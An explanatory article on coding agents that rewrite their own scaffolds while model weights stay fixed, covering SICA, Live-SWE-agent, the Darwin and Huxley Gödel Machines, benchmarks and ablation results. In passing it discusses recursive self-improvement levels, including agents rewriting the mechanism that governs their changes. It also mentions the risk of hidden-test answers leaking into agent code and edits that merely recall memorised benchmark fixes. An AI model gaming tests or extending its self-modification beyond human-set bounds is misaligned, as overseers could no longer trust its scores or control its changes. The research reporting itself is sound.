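# Can code-editing agents improve without updating model weights?

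## What counts as improvement when the model stays fixed

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write, run and repair software. Given a bug to fix, it opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again until the tests pass or its budget runs out. Apart from the language model, the agent itself consists of ordinary code and text files, which a coding agent can also edit. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups therefore let agents rewrite their own software while leaving the model unchanged. How far this can go depends a good deal on what one counts as improvement.

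### The model and the software around it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one word at a time. Its output depends on its *weights*, the numbers inside the network that training sets. A *fixed model* is one whose weights nobody changes during the period being discussed; many papers call it "frozen". Ordinary use does not change the weights, so a fixed model keeps no memory of past work. When it produces the next word, it can draw only on its weights and its *context window*, the text it can read at once.

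Other software has to fill that window and act on the model's output. Typically, this software sends the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to run a test file. The software runs the file, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the loop reaches a limit. The *scaffold* is everything in this setup except the model: instructions, tools, memory, control flow and checks. Many papers from 2026 call it a "harness", and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) reports that practitioners increasingly describe an agent as a model plus a harness.

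Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write the agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. They divide the scaffold into four parts, Σ = (p, m, T, g): the prompts or standing instructions p, the memory m with its rules for storing and retrieving, the tools T with the formats for calling them, and the control logic g, which covers such things as scheduling and safety limits. Behaviour depends on both halves of the pair, so it can change while θ does not. From one generation of a self-editing agent to the next, in slightly simplified form,

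θₜ₊₁ = θₜ  and  Σₜ₊₁ = U(Σ₀, …, Σₜ, Eₜ)

where Eₜ is the material that running the current agent yields (logs, test results, critiques, proposed edits) and U is the procedure that turns this material into a new scaffold.

To count as improvement, a change has to last beyond the session. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its next attempt has adapted, but the adaptation exists only in the session's text, which the software then discards. Ren and colleagues treat this text as a separate quantity, not as part of the agent. If the agent instead adds a line to its standing instructions telling it to update the database before running tests in this repository, that changes Σ, because the next session starts with the line in place.

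### Three claims under one word

Papers on self-improving agents use "improve" for claims of very different strength. To distinguish these claims, let S(Σ) be the average score of the agent (θ, Σ) on *held-out tasks*, which are tasks the editing process has no access to.

The weakest claim is a one-off gain, meaning that S(Σ₁) is higher than S(Σ₀). A before-and-after comparison can establish this if both versions use the same model, are tested on the same held-out tasks and get the same budget of time and text. Each version also needs several runs, because a model's output varies between runs. A one-off gain doesn't require a loop, since a human engineer can produce one by writing a better set of tools. The comparison also gives no reason to expect that another edit would help.

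A stronger claim is that S(Σₜ) keeps rising over many generations. To test this, researchers need the held-out score after each round, over enough rounds to see whether late edits still help. They also need to check that the agent can still do what it could do before. A comparison agent should use the same amount of computing without editing itself, because more attempts alone can raise a score. Published results do not always pass such checks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beneath the Surface* that repeated harness edits can raise benchmark scores with the weights unchanged, but that the gains are unreliable and costly.

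The strongest claim is that the *improver*, the part of the system that writes the changes, gets better at making further gains. The improver may be the agent itself. A rising score does not establish this claim, because an improver that never changes and finds one useful edit in every ten attempts will also raise the score for as long as useful edits remain. A score that levels off does not refute it either, since the easy failures tend to be fixed first and a more skilled improver may be working on harder ones. To settle the matter, researchers could give an early improver and a late one the same starting scaffold and the same number of attempts, then compare how much each adds to the held-out score. If the late one repeatedly adds more, skill at improving has grown.

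Two surveys from 2026 make a similar distinction between improving a system and improving the way it is updated. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated optimisation does not by itself establish *recursive self-improvement*, the usual name for the strongest claim of improvement. They set separate criteria for task gains, keeping earlier capabilities and better update procedures. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) grades systems on five levels. At level 3, a system proposes, applies and validates changes to itself without human help, but the mechanism that governs those changes stays fixed or under human control. At level 4, the system also rewrites that mechanism within a bounded domain, and at level 5, its ability to improve carries over to broad and changing domains.

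The levels are useful for describing what a system may edit, but being allowed to edit the improver is not evidence that the edited improver works better. A level 4 design therefore needs the exchange test as much as any other. From the studies so far, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing more of them. They do not find unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

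### Improving a product and improving an agent

Some systems' results improve over many rounds even though the agent never changes. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes one that wraps an existing coding agent in a longer cycle and calls it in three roles. The planner reads the specification, the current code and the latest test report, then picks one bounded piece of work. The developer writes the code. The tester, which can run the code but not change it, checks it against the plan and the specification and writes a report for the planner to use in the next round.

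Yan and colleagues tested the cycle on 45 tasks from GameCraft-Bench, a benchmark in which agents build complete, playable video games, using OpenAI's Codex CLI as the agent and GPT-5.5 as the model. The plain agent scored 49.58 out of 100 in one pass. With the cycle, it scored 59.71 after one loop, 64.84 after two and 71.52 after three. Extra passes explain only part of this gain, because the plain agent reached 58.24 when the researchers told it to continue for three passes.

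The system also ran for ten loops on 15 tasks from FrontierSWE, a set of harder engineering problems. The software's win rate against other versions rose from 39.33% after three loops to 72.67% after ten, compared with 27.33% for the plain agent's version. Each version was compared only with others from the same run and the plain agent's version, so the win rate ranks the versions but does not measure how much better the last one is. In a separate trial with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the system spent 70 loops building a first-person shooter from a written list of requirements. People stepped in only to restore network or model access.

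The model, the coding agent, the role instructions and the rules of the cycle stay fixed throughout the run, while the game and the file of evidence about what works in it grow. The published algorithm starts each new specification with an empty workspace and an empty evidence record, so a second game begins where the first one did. In the notation above, θ and Σ are both constant, and what improves lies outside A. One of the team's experiments fits this reading. When the developer had to rebuild the game from nothing in each loop but still received the test evidence, the score after three loops was 63.67 instead of 71.52, so a good part of the gain was in the accumulated code.

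These figures also include a gain from a better scaffold. Adding a planner and a tester raises the single-pass result from 49.58 to 59.71, with nearly the same amount of text processed. Yan and colleagues, rather than the agent, designed that scaffold, so this is a one-off human improvement, and the further gains on top of it are in the product. They contrast this with systems such as *Self-Harness* (2026), in which the agent diagnoses and edits its own harness.

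Stored notes can make it hard to tell whether the agent or the project has improved. The test reports in Harness-of-Harness, for example, remain after a session ends and influence later ones, much as an agent's memory does. A practical way to decide is to give the agent an unrelated task and check whether the notes help. If they do, the agent has improved, but if they help only with the project that produced them, the improvement is to the project.

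### From proof to testing

The idea of a machine that improves itself is older than language models. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. His argument includes no mechanism and starts from a machine that already outdoes its makers. Yudkowsky later used "recursive self-improvement" for the feedback loop in which an AI applies its intelligence to the machinery that produces that intelligence. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, dates this use to 2008 and follows the idea into present work on harnesses.

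Early programs that tried to improve themselves had trouble judging their own changes. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules as pieces of code that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and threw out unproductive rules.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, offered a strict answer: the machine may rewrite itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its starting software has two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, what the designers know of the environment, the software itself, and a utility function, which in the standard case is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

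u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's internal state, Env the state of its environment, r the reward at each time step and T the end of the machine's life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites, along with attempted proofs that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds a valid proof, the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

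The test compares making a rewrite now with leaving the code alone. A machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the value of waiting includes that possibility. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore better than waiting for any alternative, and Schmidhuber proves that each accepted change is globally optimal relative to the axioms and the machine's resources. But the machine must ignore every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms, and a real machine also has to find its proofs within limited time and memory.

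A coding agent cannot prove that an edit to itself will help. Whether a new search tool is useful, for example, depends on how a particular language model responds to it, and nobody has axioms for that. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the self-rewriting but replaces the proof with a benchmark. Its agent edits its own code around a frozen model, and tests measure the result. This makes much more possible, since an edit can count as useful without anyone knowing why it works, but it gives up the guarantee that a proof provided. A test score is evidence about the tested tasks under the test conditions, and it can be wrong by chance. Present systems are also narrower than Schmidhuber's design, because the Gödel machine could rewrite all of itself, while a fixed-model agent cannot change the model's weights, θ.

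### The benchmarks

Because this research uses tests instead of proofs to judge improvement, its conclusions depend heavily on the tests, and three benchmarks recur. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects; the agent must change the code so that it passes tests that the model does not see. Polyglot, created for the leaderboard of the open-source coding assistant Aider (2024), consists of the 225 hardest of 697 practice exercises in six programming languages. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or training a small model, and uses a test program to check the outcome; version 2.0 has 89 tasks, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

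OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company no longer reports scores on that benchmark. Its reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems they audited, and every leading model they examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. Memorised answers distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between scaffolds around one model, since both versions of the agent use the same model, with the same memorised answers. But an edit that only helps the model recall a known fix would still look like an improvement.

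Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench cannot be compared because the tasks change. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, and by September 2026 its top score had reached 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks and altered 19, and Terminal-Bench treats such changes as grounds for rerunning every agent.

Scores within a single version of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard give a rough idea of how much Σ matters when θ stays the same. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex CLI, its maker's own scaffold, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold that works with any model. The margins of error are about two points, so the gap is probably real. Claude 5 Fable scores 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, but the margins of error for those two scores overlap.

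## How changes to tools, instructions and memory make a fixed model do more

Leaderboards compare whole scaffolds, so they do not show which part of a scaffold caused a difference in scores. Different parts control what the model reads, what happens when it requests an action, and when the run stops. A model that could fix a bug may still fail because the relevant file was never in its context window, an edit command did nothing, or the run ended too early. If a change to the scaffold removes that obstacle, the model can succeed with the same weights.

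*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent whose only tool was a shell, the text interface in which programmers type commands. An automated loop then edited the agent's scaffold for ten rounds. With GPT-5.4 as the model throughout, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. To test several of the edited parts separately, the researchers put them into the original agent one at a time.

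| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| New middleware only | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| New instructions only | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| All new parts | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Middleware is code that runs at set points in the agent's loop, whether or not the model calls it. The differences are small in absolute terms: memory gained five tasks, tools three and middleware two, while the instructions lost two. The gains also overlap, since those three add up to 11.1 points but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute this to repeated checking. The memory, middleware and instructions all prompt the agent to verify its work, and on long tasks the extra checks use up the budget.

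### Instructions

Standing instructions help when a model has a skill but does not use it at the right moment. In the *Self-Harness* experiments, for example, one retained edit was an instruction to create a first version of the required file early and improve it afterwards.

An instruction only works if the agent has the means to follow it. Lin and colleagues tested 79 lines of new instructions, which were general rules for how to work and depended on the other new parts. That may be why the instructions did not help on their own. The agent solved two fewer tasks with them, but that difference is too small to show harm.

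Instructions also take up space in the context window at every step. *Harness^2* (2026) sorts the editable parts of its scaffold by when they reach the model. The model receives the main instructions, fixed rules, long-term memory and guidance on tools at every call, but receives a *skill*, a stored procedure for one kind of task, only when it loads one.

### Tools

Some tools fail without reporting it. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `sed`, a standard shell command for replacing text. If the text to be replaced is not in the file, `sed` changes nothing but still returns a success code, and the model carries on as if the edit had worked. The paper's agent wrote its own editing tool, which prints a warning when it cannot find the text. This gives the model the information it needs to correct the mistake.

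Other tools save the agent steps. A search tool from the same study skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 results. The shell can do the same, but the agent has to write one long command or several short ones, and could make a mistake in any of them.

How much ready-made tools help depends on the model. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) kept an agent's basic loop fixed and varied the parts around it, using four models. The smallest, Nemotron-3 30B, solved 10.2% of SWE-bench Verified with only a shell and 25.2% with a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files. With only the shell, it kept calling tools that it had learned to use in training but that this scaffold didn't have. The largest, Nemotron-3 550B, did slightly better with only the shell (69.4% against 65.8%), at less than half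 the cost. It could combine several operations in one command, so the extra tools mainly added steps.

### Context management

A long session eventually fills the context window, and the run stops with an error unless the agent can free space. Fan and colleagues compared several ways to do this, such as replacing old tool output with a short placeholder or having the model summarise earlier work. They measured windows in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

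With a 32,000-token context window and no remedy for overflow, 78.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed, and most ended while the agent was still looking for the relevant code. Every remedy eliminated the overflows. The remedies raised success by 35.7 points on average with this window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. The agents worked through much the same phases as before but got further.

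In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) found a similar effect with a context window of 20,480 tokens. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169.

In one of the remedies they tested, Fan and colleagues stored the removed text outside the context window and gave the models a tool to retrieve it. The models rarely used the tool, and it did not improve accuracy. Stored information therefore helps only if it reaches the context window when the model needs it.

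### Stored notes and skills

A fixed model retains nothing between sessions, so an agent can repeat a mistake it has already corrected, but stored notes can prevent this. Lin and colleagues tested a memory of just 12 lessons about cases that are easy to get wrong, such as how to lay out a source package. It produced the largest gain of any single part.

Notes that a model writes for itself are less dependable than notes curated by people. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills curated by people raised success by 18.2 to 24.8 points in three agent setups. When one session wrote a skill and a fresh session used it, success was 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. A likely reason is that a model writing from what it already knows gives the next session little new information and may add errors.

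Refining skills in a loop seems to help. In *Skill^∞* (2026), GPT-6 Luna scored 60.7% on the same benchmark with skills refined this way, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skill and 42.9% with skills it wrote itself without the loop. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) also reports a gain from skills that its agent created, from 74.9% to 85.2%, but only on tasks for which the agent had produced a skill.

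Skills meant to help an agent can make it perform worse. Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, added 31 public skills to web-development projects and found that average success fell slightly for all four models, while token costs rose by 72% to 394%. For some models, irrelevant text of the same length caused most of the loss, so the added length was the main problem. Other models handled the length but did worse because of the skills' content.

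### Control flow and final checks

Control flow, which determines what happens between one model call and the next, can keep a model from stopping too soon. Fan and colleagues had their agent maintain a written plan, which the software showed to the model at every turn. For Nemotron-3 30B, this cut the share of SWE-bench runs that ended without any edit from 68.6% to 27.8%, and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. Nemotron-3 550B rarely stopped early, and for that model the plan mainly removed redundant checks. This lowered costs by about 30%, while the success rate fell by two points.

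Control flow can also divide a task between a main agent and *sub-agents*. A sub-agent is a separate series of model calls with its own context window, and only its result returns to the main agent. The details of a long search therefore don't take up context that the main agent needs for the rest of the task.

A check before submission catches work that the model wrongly considers finished. Lin and colleagues tested middleware that stops the agent when it tries to finish and makes it run one check similar to the benchmark's own. The agent then solved all four easy tasks, but on hard tasks it had longer runs without solving more of them.

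These repairs matter most when the starting scaffold has a serious defect, and established products have fewer of those. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as running the same scaffold again, and no scaffold was consistently best. Some models were exceptions, with OpenCode trailing by 8 to 9 points on one and leading by 14 on another. Token use can vary much more than success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), success rates differed by at most 8 points across three scaffolds, while tokens per solved task varied 40-fold.

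### SICA: an agent that repairs its own tools

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent called SICA find and make such repairs itself. SICA can edit all of its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and sub-agents. The models stayed fixed. SICA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of its work and OpenAI's o3-mini for a sub-agent that handled difficult reasoning.

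In each round, the current version of SICA attempts a set of benchmark problems, and the results go into an archive of all versions. The best version so far then studies the archive, picks an improvement and writes the next version. A utility function determines which version is best:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

The score runs from 0 to 1, and cost and time are per problem. The software cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its score. Suppose an attempt costs $2. Solving the problem in two minutes scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85, while failing in two minutes scores 0.35. An attempt that has the right answer in place but then reaches the time limit also scores (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35, so the function rewards speed heavily.

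Many of SICA's edits to its own code made it faster. At first it could only overwrite whole files, which was slow and used many tokens, but it soon wrote tools that change only selected lines. In round 9, it added a tool that analyses the structure of Python code to find where a function or variable is defined. Its score on a fixed set of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 27% to 47% in that round.

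The score on those 50 problems rose from 17% to a high of 53% in round 14, though it fell from 44% to 27% just before that high. The score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%. The 15 rounds cost about $7,000.

A rise of 36 points is too large to be chance, but it does not mean that SICA became three times as good at programming. Robeyns and colleagues note that the five-minute limit probably held the first score below what the model could do, and that much of the early gain came from faster editing. Some of the improvement therefore came from ability that the model already had but could not fully use with the first scaffold. The versions were also selected partly on the same 50 problems, so the 53% is not a held-out score. It is the highest of 16 noisy results, which inflates it somewhat.

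SICA improved little in a separate run on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its additions to itself included a symbolic calculator, a geometry specialist and a verifier. The system averaged 76% across the two tests, while o3-mini alone, at its high reasoning setting, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA Diamond. In many runs, the main agent simply passed the question to the o3-mini sub-agent. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps sometimes interrupted the model's own reasoning.

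A self-contained question requires no searching through files and little editing, so better tools can prevent fewer failures. The result does not rule out that scaffolds can help with reasoning, because o3-mini already did well on these tests and had limited room to improve.

SICA's early ideas also strongly influenced its later ones. Many proposals were variations on the same theme, and a poor first idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to worse suggestions. The agent reads about earlier versions in its archive before choosing its next edit, which may lead it back to familiar ideas. A run's result therefore depends partly on luck at the start, so a better scaffold may still exist when a run stalls, and repeating a successful run may produce a worse result.

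### Live-SWE-agent: tools that last for one task

SICA carries its edits from one round to the next. Xia and colleagues instead had their agent, Live-SWE-agent, write new tools while it worked on a single problem. It starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that gives the model only a shell. They added instructions for writing a tool as a script and a short reminder after each step to consider whether a new tool would help.

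With the instructions and reminders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. On a sample of 50 problems, the agent solved 62% with neither, 64% with the instructions alone and 76% with both. The gain in the sample is about three times the gain on the full benchmark, so it probably overstates the effect. Agents that received only the instructions wrote 2.92 tools per problem, close to the 3.28 written by agents that also received reminders. If the reminders do help, they more likely do so by making the tools suit the problem better than by increasing the number of tools.

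A model must already be somewhat capable to write useful tools. GPT-5-Nano's success rate fell from 44% to 14% because it did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent adapts during a task but does not improve from one task to the next, because the system discards each changed agent when its task ends. For example, while working on openlibrary, a book-cataloguing project, the agent wrote a script that turns catalogue records in the MARC format into readable text. It could use the script for the rest of that task, but it starts the next openlibrary problem with only the shell, even if the problem involves the same kind of record. Only the instructions and the reminder, which people wrote, carry over between tasks.

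Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools as skills, but warn that a large collection can overwhelm or mislead an agent. Saving tools would mean the agent doesn't have to write them again, but it would also keep bad ones.

### A script that makes patches testable

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives an illustration, not an experiment, in which a saved tool would let a fixed model do something new. An agent is trying to fix a bug, but the test it relies on is flaky, meaning it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the bug.

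Suppose other tests leave data behind in a shared database. The agent writes a correct patch, but the leftover data makes a test fail. The agent cannot tell this failure from one caused by a bad patch, so it may discard the correct patch and try a worse one.

The agent then writes a short script that creates an empty database, runs only this test and deletes the database afterwards. When it tries the correct patch again, the test passes, while a wrong patch still fails. The model could already write the correct patch, and the script now lets it tell that the patch is correct.

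The script is just as useful in later rounds. It lets the agent try a riskier change, such as rewriting the function that caused the bug, and check whether it worked. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe this as expanding the set of changes the agent can reach without updating its weights, although they assume that the model still sets an ultimate limit.

To reuse the script in later sessions, the agent has to save it where it can find it again and add a note about when to use it. The note should also cover what the script cannot detect. If the real bug is that one part of the program leaves bad data for another, an empty database will hide it, and the agent will accept a patch that fails in normal use. The agent therefore still needs to run the full set of tests before submitting the patch.

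## How an agent proposes, tests and keeps changes to its own code

An agent that edits its own code has to decide after each edit whether to keep the result, and then which version to edit next. SICA always edits its best version so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version that still works and can return to any of them. Two later systems each change one part of this procedure. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a different rule to choose which version to edit, and the Mendel Gödel Machine gives the agent more evidence before each edit.

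### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

DGM starts from a deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. This agent is the first entry in the *archive*, which stores all working versions and their scores. In each round, an existing agent, the *parent*, edits a copy of itself to produce one new agent, the *child*.

To choose the parent, DGM gives each agent i a weight that depends on its benchmark score αᵢ, between 0 and 1, and on nᵢ, the number of its children that can still edit code:

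wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of choosing agent i. The first factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the second gives more weight to agents with few working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves only 20% of its tasks. Any agent without a perfect score can still become a parent.

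Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It reads the parent's code and the full record of the failed task, including the log, the patch, the hidden tests and their results. It then writes a feature request for one improvement that should help with any repository. Because o1 sees the hidden tests, their answers could leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that people designed this step specifically for coding benchmarks. DGM cannot edit this step, the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

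The parent then handles the feature request like any other programming task, with its own code as the repository. The edited copy becomes the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

DGM tests the child in stages to save money. It first gives the child 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that passes this check attempts 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of all 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140. On Polyglot, a child must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach a 50-task test.

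A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) met this standard. Keeping weak agents was useful because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored below its parent. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from one of the groups behind the system, credits some of these weaker ancestors with features that later led to large gains.

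### Scores, models and cost

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with the final agent tested on 200 problems. On Polyglot, the best score rose from 7 (14.0%) to 19 (38.0%) of the 50 tasks used in the search. The full set of 225 tasks gives a better estimate, because DGM did not select the best agent by its score on that set. The starting agent solved 32 of the 225 tasks (14.2%), and the best agent solved 69 (30.7%).

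Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and also solved the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing probably accounted for most of that, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or over $14,000 for 41 working agents. Running one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost $5.

Many of the edits resemble SICA's, such as tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single piece of text. Others made the agent attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account and have a model choose the best result. Zhang and colleagues note that the better agents also cost more to run. Some of the gain therefore comes from spending more on each task, and the scores do not separate this from the effect of better tools.

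### Where the gains came from

Zhang and colleagues ran two *ablations* (repeats of an experiment with one part removed) and a third comparison that changed the rule for choosing parents.

| Version | Who writes the edits | Which agent comes next | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The chosen parent | Any, by the formula | 50.0% | 38.0% (19) |
| Fixed improver | The starting agent | Any, by the formula | 39.0% | 28.0% (14) |
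| No archive | The latest agent | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% (7) |
| Greedy | The best agent | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% (15) |

The SWE-bench scores do not all seem to be based on the same number of tasks. The two ablation scores match 78 and 46 tasks out of 200, but no whole number of tasks out of 200 gives 39.7%, while 23 out of 58 does.

With the improver fixed, the starting agent wrote every edit, but the formula still determined which agent's code it edited. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two-thirds of the gain did not require a better improver. The other 11 points suggest that later agents were better at editing. So does the share of children that worked, which was 32.5% with the fixed improver and 51.3% in the full system. The comparison is not quite even because the full run cost more than twice as much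 as either ablation, probably in part because more of its children worked and went on to further tests. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no spread for the ablations.

Without the archive, the system gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Each agent had to build on the one before it, so a single bad edit held back every later agent. The greedy version could return to its best agent, which recovered 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench and 8 of the 12 tasks lost on Polyglot. The remaining difference suggests that branching from agents that are not currently the best also helps, although the SWE-bench evidence for this is less certain because the sample was smaller.

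Keeping an archive may help less with newer models. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) compared archive search with linear search, which always revises the latest agent, over ten revisions. It tested the resulting agents on 110 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. With DeepSeek V4 models, archive search solved more Verified tasks (95 to 90) but fewer Multilingual tasks (42 to 44). With GPT-5.6 models, linear search solved more of both (85 to 84 and 36 to 34).

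Their linear search had an advantage over DGM's version without an archive because at the end it could return any earlier candidate that had scored well on ten development tasks. A search is also less likely to get stuck in ten revisions than in 80. An archive is probably most useful in long runs and when edits often break the agent.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

DGM's rule is based on the assumption that an agent with a high benchmark score is also a good parent, meaning that its descendants will perform well. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's score often doesn't match how well its descendants perform. Their system, HGM, instead evaluates an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

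The quantity they want to know is *clade metaproductivity*, or CMP. If the search ends by picking the agent that is truly best, CMP is

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over all a′ in the final clade of a

where U(a′) is the average success rate of agent a′ on the benchmark. In words, CMP is the score that the best member of the clade can be expected to have when the search ends. An agent with a modest score can have a high CMP if it leads to better ones.

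Wang and colleagues prove that a system with exact CMP values could accept the same edits as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs uses no resources and that each edit uses one unit of a known budget. HGM does not have exact CMP values, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate them but does not guarantee that HGM will choose well.

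To estimate CMP, HGM pools all the test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

This is an average, while CMP concerns the best member. HGM reduces the difference by running more tests on agents that have done well, which gives them more weight in the average.

To choose a parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 that is wide when the agent has few results and narrow when it has many. It then picks the agent with the highest draw. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, favours agents with good records but still gives those with few results a chance. As the budget runs out, HGM narrows the curves so that the choice depends more on the estimates.

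HGM also separates editing from testing. DGM runs a batch of tests on each child immediately, whereas HGM runs one task at a time and can drop an agent that keeps failing. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of agents is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. The archive can hold about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800.

### A high score that misleads

Suppose an archive contains two agents, A and B, each with two children, and every agent has attempted 20 tasks. A submits its first patch without rechecking it. This saves time on short tasks, but A edits its own code the same way, so its children contain mistakes. B has a tool for careful editing, which slows it down on the benchmark but produces sound children.

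| Agent | Own score | Children's scores | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 and 8 of 20 | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 11 and 11 of 20 | 32 of 60 (53%) |

A has the best score in the archive, so a greedy search extends it again and will probably get another faulty child. HGM's estimate ranks B above A as a parent, and also ranks each of B's children, at 55%, above A.

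DGM's formula gives A more weight than B (0.24 versus 0.17). But B's children have no children yet, so each has a weight of 0.62, and DGM would probably extend one of them next. Favoring agents that have not yet been extended can make up for a misleading score, although it uses no evidence about what the agents' descendants achieved.

A new agent is the only member of its clade, so its estimated CMP is just its own score. At the start, HGM would therefore also have ranked A higher, and only the results of A's children could correct this.

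### How well the estimate works

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues used completed searches to find the best score that any descendant of each agent had reached. They then calculated how strongly each system's measure correlated with that score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. For DGM and SICA, the measure was the agent's own score. For HGM, it was the clade estimate, calculated without the agent's own results or the branch containing its best descendant, because that branch included the score being predicted.

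On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for HGM, 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for DGM. On Polyglot, it was 0.63 for HGM, 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for DGM. These figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, HGM still has the highest correlation, but its lead over SICA on SWE-bench is smaller (0.51 against 0.44). Each figure also comes from that system's own search, so the three measures were not tested on the same descendants.

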